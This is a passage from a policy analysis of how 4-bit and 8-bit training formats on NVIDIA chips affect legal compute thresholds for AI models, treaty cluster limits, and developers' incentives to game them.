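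Like the small-scale multipliers, these weights apply to a complete recipe, including its high-precision parts. If a quarter of a run's operations stayed at 16 bits and counted in full, an overall weight of 0.92 would imply a weight of (0.92 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.89 for the 4-bit operations. Newer models still keep some parts at higher precision. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (November 2026) describes a model with most of its weights in NVFP4 but its last four layers in MXFP8.

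### Inkling 2 Small's two precisions

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a larger model on 5 November, with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. The lab kept the same mix of formats from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning, with NVFP4 in the expert layers of the forward pass and MXFP8 in the backward pass.

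This split suits the two passes because the size of each rounding error matters most in the forward pass, while a consistent tendency to round up or down (bias) does the most harm in the backward pass, where random errors average out.

Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 0.2 on each of 10,000 tokens, and the chip can store only 0 or 0.5, the two lowest non-negative values in E2M1 (with a scale factor of 1). Rounding to the nearest value gives 0 every time, so the weight never moves, however many tokens the developer adds. Stochastic rounding stores 0.5 for about 40% of the tokens and 0 for the rest. The error on each token is then 0.2 or 0.3, compared with 0.2 under nearest rounding, but the average is typically within about 0.002 of the true gradient.

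Using eight bits also reduces the rounding bias itself. The nearest E4M3 value to 0.2 is about 0.203, so even a chip that always rounded 0.2 to that value would get the average wrong by only 0.003. Thinking Machines Lab combined MXFP8 with stochastic rounding to protect the gradients further.

The main reason to use 4 bits in the forward pass is speed, even though the size of the error matters there. The speed is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many answers that can each run to tens of thousands of tokens. For every token, the chip has to load the model's weights from memory, and an NVFP4 weight takes up little more than half the space of an MXFP8 one. The lab also wanted to release a 4-bit model, and running the forward pass in NVFP4 during training let it do so without a separate conversion at the end.

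The backward pass did not need to run in MXFP8. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training ran most of the backward pass in NVFP4 and used stochastic rounding to control the bias. Developers therefore have a working method for moving more operations from 8 to 4 bits.

### A sixfold peak and an 8% gain

NVFP4's peak speed on the GB300 is six times that of BF16 and three times that of MXFP8. But Thinking Machines Lab's largest jobs ran only 8% faster in pretraining and 20% faster in reinforcement learning with NVFP4 than they did entirely in MXFP8.

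Making some operations three times faster speeds up a whole run by much less if those operations take up only a small share of its time. If that share is f in an MXFP8 run, the new run takes 1 − f + f/3 of the original time. An 8% gain in speed means the new run takes 1/1.08, or 93%, of the original time, which gives f ≈ 0.11. A 20% gain gives f = 0.25. The lab's pretraining result is therefore consistent with only 11% of the time having gone on work that NVFP4 could speed up fully. The real share was probably larger, with a smaller speedup on each operation. Once the arithmetic became faster, communication between the chips limited the run's speed, and the lab had to compress that traffic too.

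If the whole forward pass ran in NVFP4 and the backward pass in MXFP8, weights based on GB300 throughput would make the compute total 22% lower than for a run entirely in MXFP8. The measured saving in pretraining time was about 7%. A regulator who used peak speeds to estimate resources would therefore overstate the developer's saving by a factor of about three.

There is less evidence on how low precision affects what a model learns from reinforcement learning. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) compared BF16 with five low-precision set-ups on a 30-billion-parameter model, using eight chips. The model's rewards during training followed nearly the same path in every set-up, and it generated answers faster with both MXFP8 and NVFP4. That suggests a weight close to 1 for this stage, but a run on eight chips is tiny by current standards. Rewards on the training tasks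 also don't show whether the model would do equally well on new ones.

### How quickly new formats spread

Past formats took several years to become standard. *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined the technical reports and code of notable models released since 2008. FP16 and BF16 were each used in a small share of new models within two years, reached half in about the third year and became the default within five. From this pattern, Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following later.

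Within 18 months of that forecast, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines Lab had both published large models trained partly in 4 bits. Two early adopters aren't enough to show that 4-bit training has become standard, and NVIDIA has a commercial interest in showing that its format works. Still, a law written now would probably be in force when 4-bit training is common.

Nobody outside the companies can say how common low-precision training already is. Epoch AI could identify the training format for only 272 of 837 models, and many high-profile recent models were missing because their developers now publish less technical detail. It also found that models that adopt new formats early tend to be in the top 10% by compute in a given year. They are therefore also the most likely to be near a compute threshold, and a regulator that wants to know their precision will usually have to ask the developer.

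## Which models and clusters would each rule bring into scope?

Low precision lets the same chips perform more operations per second, so if every operation counts equally, cheaper training runs cross a fixed threshold. At peak speeds, moving from BF16 to NVFP4 on NVIDIA's GB300 cuts the cost of reaching a threshold by five sixths. In one measured comparison the saving was about 40%, and weighting operations by bit length would more than cancel it. Cluster thresholds need separate treatment because they are based on how fast the hardware could run, regardless of how it is used.

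### One budget in three formats

A company that rents 1,000 GB300s for 90 days would pay about $8.6 million at $4 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilisation for large runs. At 40%, the middle of that range, the company could perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16, 1.6 × 10²⁵ in MXFP8 or 4.7 × 10²⁵ in NVFP4. The same rental would therefore stay below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in BF16 but reach almost five times that threshold in NVFP4.

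The table shows how many chip-days (one chip running for one day) it takes to reach each threshold, using the peak speeds from Thinking Machines Lab and 40% utilisation throughout.

| Format | Operations per chip-day | Chip-days to 10²⁵ | Chip-days to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 116,000 | 1,160,000 |
| MXFP8 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 58,000 | 580,000 |
| NVFP4 | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 19,000 | 190,000 |

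Utilisation falls as the format narrows. NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Pretraining with Megatron Bridge* timed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a single GB300. The model ran at 1,399 trillion operations per second in BF16, which is 56% of the peak, and at 2,347 trillion with most layers in NVFP4, which is 16% of that format's peak. The speedup was 1.68 times, although the peak is about six times higher in NVFP4. Part of the shortfall arises because the chip has to convert its inputs to the low-precision format and calculate their scale factors at every step, as NVIDIA's *GEMM Speedups Across Precisions* explains.

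The closest comparison for MXFP8 is on the B200, an earlier chip in the same family. In NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, a similar model trained 1.32 times as fast in MXFP8 as in BF16. At these measured speedups, the company would perform 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days with MXFP8 and 1.3 × 10²⁵ with NVFP4, both still above the EU threshold, but not by much.

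The speedup from lower precision depends heavily on the model. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists NVFP4 as 49% faster than MXFP8 for Llama 3.1 405B, but less than 3% faster for Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model. For DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model, NVIDIA's *Performance Summary Archive* shows MXFP8 as only 13% faster than BF16. A later software release made DeepSeek-V3 about 50% faster in MXFP8 on the same number and type of chips, so better software reduced the chip time needed to reach the threshold with this model more than the narrower format did.

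### What a bit-length weight would change

If operations are weighted by bit length, a developer needs 2 × 10²⁵ MXFP8 operations or 4 × 10²⁵ NVFP4 operations to reach a threshold of 10²⁵. The next table compares the chip-days needed. The "measured" columns apply the speedups of 1.32 and 1.68 to the same BF16 figure. For a threshold of 10²⁶, every figure is ten times as large.

| Format | Equal counting, peak | Equal counting, measured | Bit-length weight, peak | Bit-length weight, measured |
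|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| MXFP8 | 58,000 | 88,000 | 116,000 | 175,000 |
| NVFP4 | 19,000 | 69,000 | 77,000 | 276,000 |

At peak speeds, the weight works roughly as its supporters would hope. An MXFP8 run takes as much chip time to reach the threshold as a BF16 run. An NVFP4 run takes two thirds as much, compared with one sixth if all operations counted equally.

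At measured speeds, a bit-length weight discounts low-precision operations by more than they speed up training. A developer whose operations all counted as 4-bit could use 2.4 times as much chip time as a BF16 developer before the law applied. That figure is somewhat too high, because NVIDIA kept the last 4 of the Llama model's 32 layers in BF16. Including those layers raises the average weight from 0.25 to about 0.34, but the NVFP4 developer could still use 1.7 times as much chip time. A bit-length weight would therefore let developers who use low precision spend more before reaching a threshold.

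### The case for following cost

Policymakers increasingly use both development cost and compute as proxies for capability and risk, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, lists compute's link to cost among the reasons for using compute thresholds. A threshold set in operations therefore also corresponds roughly to a level of spending.

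The format affects how large that budget is. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations on NVIDIA's H100, then its latest chip, would cost about $10 million, including an allowance for bugs and failed work. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. His estimate assumed FP8. In BF16, which the H100 runs at half the speed, it would have been about $21 million.

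A legislature might set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to cover companies that can spend $11 million on one run, since they can also afford safety tests, security staff and lawyers. On GB300s, $11 million pays for roughly that many operations in BF16. A start-up with $7 million could then cross the threshold by switching to NVFP4, which in NVIDIA's software means changing "a single configuration flag". The law would cover a smaller company than the legislature intended. Some of the duties cost a small company about as much as a large one, and the regulator would have to supervise another developer with the same staff. Counting low-precision operations for less would keep the law closer to its original target.

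This complaint is reasonable, but precision explains only a small part of the drift. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They expected the compute used for AI to grow about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, growth would match a speedup of 1.68 times in less than five months and the full sixfold speedup in about 15 months. The start-up would probably cross the threshold soon anyway.

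Lawmakers who worry that too many models will qualify could raise the threshold or tie it to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a threshold that rises with the largest run could end up above the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

### The run that a discount would miss

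The cost argument is weaker if the threshold is meant to find models that need a closer look. Compare two developers using GB300s:

- The first performs 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16, for about $12 million.
- The second performs 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations mostly in NVFP4, for about $10 million at the measured speed.

If loss falls with compute at the commonly assumed rate, the large 4-bit runs described earlier imply a weight of about 0.74 to 0.92 for a whole run. The second model should then match a BF16 model trained with between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, making it at least as capable as the first. Counting all operations equally covers both models. With a bit-length weight averaging 0.34, the second developer's total is only 5.2 × 10²⁴, so the law would cover only the first model, even though the second is cheaper and probably better.

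NVIDIA's comparison of formats on the B200 also suggests that little capability is lost. Its researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens in BF16 and NVFP4, using three combinations of architecture and data. Loss was slightly higher with NVFP4 in all three. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the NVFP4 models scored 45.6, 52.8 and 52.2, against 46.0, 52.7 and 53.0 for BF16. Each run used only about 5 × 10²² operations, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

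The low price of the second run could even be a reason to scrutinize it more closely, because more people can afford to repeat it. Being "well-funded" was a useful criterion for regulators partly because only well-funded developers could build the most capable models. Where that is no longer true, a threshold that tracks cost will miss some of the models it is meant to cover.

4-bit training may do more damage than this. Under the most pessimistic of the earlier assumptions, which gave a weight of 0.48, the second model would match a BF16 run of only 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Equal counting would then cover a model that a capability filter should leave out. Its developer would face some unnecessary work, but in the EU it could use test results to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. A model that a discount wrongly excludes might never get a closer look. For an initial filter, I think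 wrongly including a model is the better mistake to risk.

Lawmakers who do want to spare small companies can measure spending or chip-hours directly, but this exempts cheap models however capable they are.

### Clusters have no format until someone uses them

A training run has a definite number of operations because the developer has chosen its formats. A cluster could run in BF16 today and NVFP4 tomorrow. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and, as the law firm Fenwick notes in Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, networking of 100 gigabits per second. The number of GB300s that reach this speed depends on how the regulator rates them:

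| Rating | Operations per second, one GB300 | Chips needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 72 million |
| BF16 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40,000 |
| MXFP8 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 20,000 |
| NVFP4 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 6,700 |
| NVFP4, skipping zeros | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 5,000 |

The last row uses the higher speed that NVIDIA lists for calculations in which the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. "Theoretical maximum" most naturally means the highest speed at any precision, which would be in one of the last two rows. But the order didn't specify a precision, and the owner of 10,000 GB300s could have argued for BF16, which would put the cluster at a quarter of the threshold. A rule about speed therefore has to specify either a format or the highest speed at any precision, and it should also specify whether skipped multiplications count.

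Naming a format keeps the rule stable but can leave out clusters that run much faster in another format. A cluster of 39,000 GB300s falls just below the threshold if the rule names BF16. At 40% utilisation, it would need about 30 days to perform 10²⁶ operations in BF16. It would need about eight days in NVFP4 if each chip ran at the speed NVIDIA measured for Llama 3.1 405B on 256 chips, though chips in a cluster this large would probably run somewhat slower.

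The named format can also fall out of use. NVIDIA lists 720 quadrillion INT8 operations per second for a rack of 72 GB200s, 30 times as many as for a rack of the newer GB300s. If the law had named INT8, a company could have installed 30 times as many of the newer chips before having to report them.

"Highest at any precision" avoids both problems, but it would cover smaller clusters whenever a chipmaker speeds up its fastest format. A cluster would need 10,000 GB200s to be covered but only 6,700 GB300s, although the two chips have the same BF16 and FP8 speeds. Real training speeds up much less than the peak figures suggest, so the rule would overstate how much more the newer chips can do.

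Multiplying speed by bit width, as US export controls do, is a good compromise if the regulator uses whichever format gives the highest result. For a GB300, that format is NVFP4, which scores 1.5 times as high as BF16, close to the measured speedup of 1.68. A cluster of about 27,000 GB300s would therefore reach a threshold equivalent to 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. Weighting by bit width works fairly well for rating this chip because it scales down an exaggerated peak speed, but it works poorly for measuring a training run.

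### How proposed international agreements handle precision

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), treats training runs and hardware differently. It would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. It would also prohibit further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps all three figures.

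The draft treaty counts either the FP16-equivalent operations or the total operations in the format used, "whichever is higher", but doesn't define "equivalent". If equivalence scales with bit length, 6 × 10²³ operations in NVFP4 are equivalent to 1.5 × 10²³ in FP16, so the higher figure is the total of 6 × 10²³. The same number of operations in FP32 would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the treaty would prohibit the run. The rule therefore never reduces the count for low precision, but it can increase the count for high precision. That increase is hard to justify on capability grounds, since 32-bit arithmetic adds so little, but it would affect few developers.

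For hardware, Scher and colleagues use the H100 as a unit. They define it as 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, or as a score of 15,840 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit width). States would have to monitor any cluster above 16 of these units. For GB200s, both definitions put the limit between six and seven chips. For GB300s, the limits differ because NVFP4 is faster on the newer chip. It takes seven GB300s to exceed the FP16 limit, but only five to exceed the bit-width limit. If the treaty used raw speed at any precision, two would be enough. The draft joins the definitions with "or" and has no rule for cases where they give different results.

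The cluster limit is meant to make a secret, prohibited training run impractically slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations in FP8 at 50% utilisation. Six GB300s, the most that the FP16 definition allows without monitoring, would take about 18 months in NVFP4, at the per-chip speed measured for Llama 3.1 405B. Four GB300s, the most that the bit-width definition allows, would take about 27 months. The treaty could keep its two-year margin by applying whichever definition gives the higher rating, as it already does for training runs.

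Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds. Those four prohibit training starting at thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Two of them also cap computing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets the cap at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10²⁰.

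The format can affect whether inspectors are able to enforce such a cap. A cap of 10¹⁹ operations per second allows about 4,000 GB300s if the treaty rates them in BF16, but only about 670 if it rates them in NVFP4. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. In 16-bit speed, 4,000 GB300s match about 10,000 H100s, while 670 match about 1,700 and would draw far less than 10 megawatts. The stricter rating would prohibit many clusters that satellites could easily miss. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also warns that compute caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

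National laws could follow MIRI in using different rules for training and hardware. Counting operations equally at every precision suits a training threshold meant to identify capable models. For a hardware limit, a suitable measure is the highest value of speed times bit width across number formats. To exempt developers with small budgets as well, lawmakers could add a separate test of spending or chip-hours, which would be more accurate than discounting 4-bit operations.

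## Which rule is harder to game?

Equal counting is harder to game. Under this rule, a developer just below the threshold can gain only by raising precision, which is expensive and improves the model a little. If operations are weighted by bit length, the developer gains by lowering precision, which already saves money. Equal counting also has weaknesses, mostly in how a law defines an operation.

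### What a developer near the threshold can gain

Frontier developers work near the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) points out that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer operations than that, including reinforcement learning. A change in counting rules could move models like these across the threshold, whether or not Anthropic had the law in mind.

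Suppose a developer plans a run of just under 10²⁶ operations on GB300s, mostly in NVFP4. At the measured speed and $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $66 million. Under a rule that counts all operations equally, changing formats can improve the model for the same count only by raising the precision. In BF16, the run would cost about $111 million. If the 4-bit run has a weight of 0.92, switching to BF16 would improve the model as much as adding 9% more 4-bit operations. Those extra operations would cost about $6 million but take the run over the threshold. Switching would cost $45 million, so it makes sense only if the legal duties triggered by crossing the threshold would cost more than the difference of about $39 million.

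With a weight of 0.74, the improvement is worth about $23 million, still half its cost. BF16 is the cheaper way to improve the model only if the weight is below about 0.6, and then the developer would have had little reason to train in 4 bits.

The switch wouldn't defeat the law's purpose either, because the resulting model is equivalent to one trained in 16-bit with just under 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers who had 16-bit training in mind already chose to leave such models out.

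If the law uses a bit-length weight, a run entirely in 4 bits can use 4 × 10²⁶ operations and still count as 10²⁶. If each 4-bit operation is equivalent to 0.92 of a 16-bit one, that run is equivalent to about 3.7 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations. Real runs keep some layers at 16 bits, so the gap is smaller. With the average legal weight of 0.34 from NVIDIA's Llama test, the developer could use 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations and still count as 10²⁶, though the run would be equivalent to about 2.7 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations.

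For the same $111 million, the developer can switch from BF16 to NVFP4 and run 1.68 × 10²⁶ operations. The model improves as if it had about 55% more 16-bit training, while the legal count falls from 10²⁶ to 5.8 × 10²⁵. A developer who had never read the law would make the same choice on cost alone.

### How large a discount is safe

Let d be the weight that the law gives a low-precision operation and v its true value in 16-bit operations. Under a threshold T, the developer can do T/d operations, which are worth

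(v/d) × T

A discount therefore opens a gap whenever it exceeds the true loss of capability per operation (d < v). Equal counting opens no gap, because d is 1 and v is at most about 1.

The table applies this to a run done entirely in 4 bits. Each figure is the size of the largest run that stays under the threshold, in 16-bit operations, as a multiple of the threshold. The three values of v come from the large training runs and include the most pessimistic estimate.

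| Rule | d for 4 bits | v = 0.92 | v = 0.74 | v = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| "Standard FLOP" | 0.58 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Bit length | 0.25 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| GB300 throughput | 0.17 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Energy (product of bit widths) | 0.06 | 15 | 12 | 7.7 |

Weights based on bit length, throughput or energy would let developers do more useful training than the rule counts, even if 4-bit training harms model quality as much as the pessimistic estimate implies. Bit-length weights also undercount 8-bit training. An 8-bit operation is worth about as much as a 16-bit one, so giving it a weight of 0.5 would allow about twice as much useful training under the same threshold.

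Equal counting has the opposite fault. At v = 0.48, it covers some models that the threshold was meant to leave out, but developers can't exploit that.

A loss-based weight would close the gap exactly if d equalled v, but v rises as recipes improve. The discount would also give developers a reason to find recipes that beat the official weight. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson on this problem: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

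### Where equal counting needs careful definitions

Counting all operations equally is simple only if everyone agrees on what an operation is. A regulator could count the instructions the chip executes, or the multiplications and additions in the model's equations. The second method gives the same total however the chip does the calculation, so it resolves most of the awkward cases, but not all.

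The European Union's definition may leave out INT8 multiplications, which use integers. A developer who estimates compute with the 6ND formula will count them anyway, because the formula is the same for every number type. But an estimation formula can't widen the definition in the act, so only new wording there would settle whether these multiplications count.

Two 4-bit numbers have only 256 possible combinations, so a chip could store all the products in a table and look them up instead of multiplying. A single lookup can also return the sum of several products. A count of multiplication instructions would then be close to zero, although the model had done the same calculation. The US and EU definitions both include any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers, which might cover a lookup, but a lookup that replaced several operations would count as only one. Counting the operations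 in the model's equations gives the same total whether the chip multiplies, uses a table, or replaces multiplications with additions.

Counting operations doesn't help if the model itself uses lookups instead of matrix multiplications. The layer that turns each token into a list of numbers already does this by fetching a row from a learned table. A developer who put much more of a model's knowledge into such tables would have few operations to report under any rule, weighted or not, so the regulator would have to rely on evaluations of the model.

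**1-bit and ternary models.** If every weight is −1, 0 or +1, a chip can avoid most multiplications, but the model's equations still contain them, so the count remains 6ND. The "actual operations" that Erben and colleagues prefer to count would give a lower total. (Their 0.16ND figure measures energy.)

Researchers also disagree about how to count operations on weights of zero. NVIDIA's chips support a pattern in which half of the parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on the other half, while Casper and colleagues would count multiplications by zero if the hardware carries them out. Under either approach, the same ternary model could have different totals on different chips. Counting every active parameter, including zeros, would give the same total on every chip.

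That answer may greatly overstate capability. In the small-scale fits, models with 1-bit weights and 1-bit activations gained very little from each operation, so the case for an exception is stronger at 1 bit than at 4 bits. Still, 1-bit training is rare among large models, and a developer in the EU can use test results to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. A general discount for low precision would be a clumsy way to help these few developers.

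A chip with fast 4-bit arithmetic can use it to emulate multiplication of longer numbers. A 16-bit whole number consists of four 4-bit digits, so multiplying two such numbers takes 4 × 4 = 16 small multiplications, just as multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand does. This should count as one multiplication, because the model's equations contain only one. Counting instructions would give a figure at least 16 times too high.

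Emulation is harder to handle under a weighted rule. If the regulator counts all 16 small multiplications with a bit-length weight of 0.25, the total is 4, for an operation that would count as 1 on a chip with 16-bit arithmetic. If the regulator counts one mathematical operation and weights it by the chip's format, the total is 0.25, although the result is as exact as a 16-bit one. The model's equations have no bit width. Precision depends on how a chip carries them out, so a regulator who weights by precision has to examine the chip's instructions.

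### What an outside checker needs to know

To check a 6ND estimate, an outsider needs the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, neither of which depends on precision. Checking a weighted total also requires knowing how much of the computation used each format, including any changes during the run. For instance, NVIDIA switched formats late in one of its test runs, and someone who saw only the finished model couldn't tell when. A loss-based weight would also require loss measurements, which developers might manipulate, and Kaplan warns that basing a limit on loss has its own drawbacks.

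However, parameter and token counts are often trade secrets. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware estimate, which reveals less about the model. Cloud companies already record much of the data it requires, because they use it for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this kind of measurement "compute accounting" and notes that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on the compute used in any single job, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the job was.

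The hardware estimate does depend on precision. Suppose a cloud company's records show that a customer used 200,000 GB300 chip-days, and a regulator assumes 40% utilisation:

| Format used | Equal counting | Bit-length weight |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| MXFP8 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| NVFP4 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

At the speeds NVIDIA measured, weighting doesn't help a regulator who doesn't know the format, because the highest and lowest possible totals differ by a factor of about 1.7 under either rule. In the table, they differ by a factor of six under the equal count and only 1.5 under the weighted count, but the table assumes that every format achieves the same share of its peak speed.

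Under equal counting, a developer might be tempted to enter the 16-bit peak speed for a 4-bit run, which could make the hardware estimate up to six times too low. A comparison with the 6ND estimate should expose this, but two details of Erben and colleagues' advice would weaken the check. They suggest treating a difference of more than tenfold between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance, and a sixfold error would pass. They also recommend basing the final figure on the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which leans towards the lower one. If 6ND gives 10²⁶ and the hardware estimate is six times too low, the harmonic mean is

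2 ÷ (1/10²⁶ + 6/10²⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁵

One wrong entry would cut the reported total by more than two thirds. Erben and colleagues say the estimates normally differ by no more than about a factor of two, so a regulator should ask for an explanation whenever the gap is larger, and use the higher figure until it gets one.

### Which assumption is the cautious one

Records don't always show which format a chip was using. A developer might train one model in FP16 while running another in FP8 on the same chips, and the usual utilisation logs don't separate the two jobs. In such cases, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed of the smallest format, which gives the highest operation count because smaller formats run faster. This may overstate the total, but they accept that because the threshold is meant to find risky models.

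The advice made more sense for 8-bit formats, where the assumption at most doubles the count on most chips. On GB300s that run some work in NVFP4, a BF16 training run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations could be counted as 10²⁶. Regulators could keep the assumption as a default and let developers replace it with a documented 6ND estimate.

Under precision weighting, the smallest format also has the smallest weight. If a regulator knows from 6ND that a run took 10²⁶ operations but doesn't know the formats, a bit-length weight gives a total of 2.5 × 10²⁵ assuming 4 bits and 10²⁶ assuming 16 bits. The cautious assumption is now the largest format, and a regulator who followed the study's advice to assume the smallest would understate the total by up to a factor of four.

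If the regulator estimates compute from chip time, it is harder to tell which precision to assume. Weighting by bit length counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. At equal utilisation, a GB300 runs 4-bit operations more than four times as fast, so assuming 4 bits still gives the higher total. At measured speeds, the gain is less than fourfold, so assuming 16 bits does. The regulator would have to know how fast the chips ran before deciding which assumption avoids an undercount.

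Weighting would also let a developer lower its compute total by claiming to have used 4-bit numbers, and the evidence for that claim is in the developer's own software and logs. The same claim doesn't change a 6ND total if all operations count equally.

### What the accounting proposals leave out

Two papers from 2025 deal directly with loopholes in compute thresholds, and neither makes a recommendation on number precision.

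Casper and colleagues propose seven principles. Developers should count all the compute they use and money they spend to develop the final system, but they may leave out existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. They may use reasonable estimates, and must give regulators an itemised report that an auditor can check. Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, and regulators should update thresholds and standards regularly.

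Counting the operations the hardware carries out conflicts in one case with counting those in the model's equations. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips perform about 8ND operations instead of 6ND. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both leave out the repeated operations, and Casper and colleagues regard this omission as a potential loophole. Leaving them out seems safe here. The objection is much stronger for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher", because leaving out the teacher's training can hide a large part of what the final model depends on.

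Separate thresholds for compute and cost would help cover low-precision training, although Casper and colleagues don't propose them for that reason. Their example is synthetic data, which takes a lot of compute but little money, and 4-bit training also lowers cost relative to compute. If exceeding either threshold is enough, a cheap 4-bit run of more than 10²⁶ operations is still covered. It could escape under California's vetoed SB 1047, which required a run to exceed both. A separate cost threshold would also help if low-precision operations were discounted. The run of 4 × 10²⁶ 4-bit operations would cost about $265 million at measured speeds, so a $100 million threshold would cover it even if the discount put it below the compute threshold. At the chip's full sixfold speedup, the discounted run would cost about $74 million and fall below both thresholds.

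The itemised report could include the number format used in each stage of training. Regulators would need this information to check the hardware estimate even if operations in every format counted equally.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, look at ways to get more capability from the same training compute. They recommend adjusting the rules for four of them:

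- Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) should count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.
- For models built by distillation or similar reuse, the threshold should be up to 10 times lower, to match the compute saved.
- Expanding a trained model with new parameters saves 20% to 76% of the compute, so the US threshold should fall to 5 × 10²⁵ or even 2 × 10²⁵ for such models.
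- If a model uses far more computation than usual to answer each request, regulators should add an equivalent amount of training compute to its total.

They quote both the US and the EU wording but don't discuss the missing integer operations as a loophole.

All four adjustments make the rules stricter where an operation yields more capability than usual. A 4-bit operation yields slightly less, so the same reasoning would support a small discount, about 8% if the weight is 0.92, but not the 75% discount from weighting by bit length. That larger discount would undercount 4-bit operations by a factor of 3.7. This is nearly as large as the gap Pistillo and Villalobos want to close for model expansion, where a 76% saving is equivalent to a factor of 4.2.

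Their 15% rule for fine-tuning also shows how fragile such adjustments can be. They reason that a 2% fall in loss is large enough to distinguish from noise, and they use an exponent of 0.15 from the Chinchilla law to calculate that it takes 14.4% more compute. But that exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the law's floor. For the total loss of a model like Chinchilla, the exponent is closer to 0.02, and a 2% fall would take about 170% more compute. A legal weight for 4-bit operations based on the same kind of conversion could be wrong for the same reason.

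## Would effective compute be a better measure than either count?

Effective compute tracks capability better than either way of counting operations, because it includes the gains from better training methods. Those gains are much larger than the effect of precision. By one estimate, better methods make an operation about six times as useful each year, while 4-bit precision seems to cause a one-off loss of about 8% to 26%, based on the large 4-bit runs. But regulators and developers have no agreed way to measure effective compute, and nobody can be sure of a model's figure before training it. Effective compute is therefore a poor trigger for legal duties, and lowering the existing thresholds is a simpler way to account for better methods.

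### Precision as one factor among several

A model's effective compute is the number of operations that a fixed reference recipe would need for the same result. The recipe specifies the architecture, the training data, the optimizer and the number format. If the result is the loss on a set of test documents, effective compute is the value C_eff for which

L_ref(C_eff) = L

Here L is the new model's loss, and L_ref(C) is the loss that the reference recipe reaches with C operations.

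Suppose a developer uses C low-precision operations, each worth v 16-bit operations by a loss-based weight. The run then matches one of vC 16-bit operations with the same methods. If each of those is worth G operations with the reference recipe, then

C_eff = C × G × v

With G = 6 and v = 0.92, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of about 1.7 × 10²⁶. The figure would be 1.8 × 10²⁶ in 16-bit arithmetic, and at most 3 × 10²⁵ with the reference methods.

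A regulator who knows the model's loss doesn't need to work out v. Any damage from low precision raises the loss, which lowers the effective compute. A separate discount for 4-bit operations would count the same damage twice.

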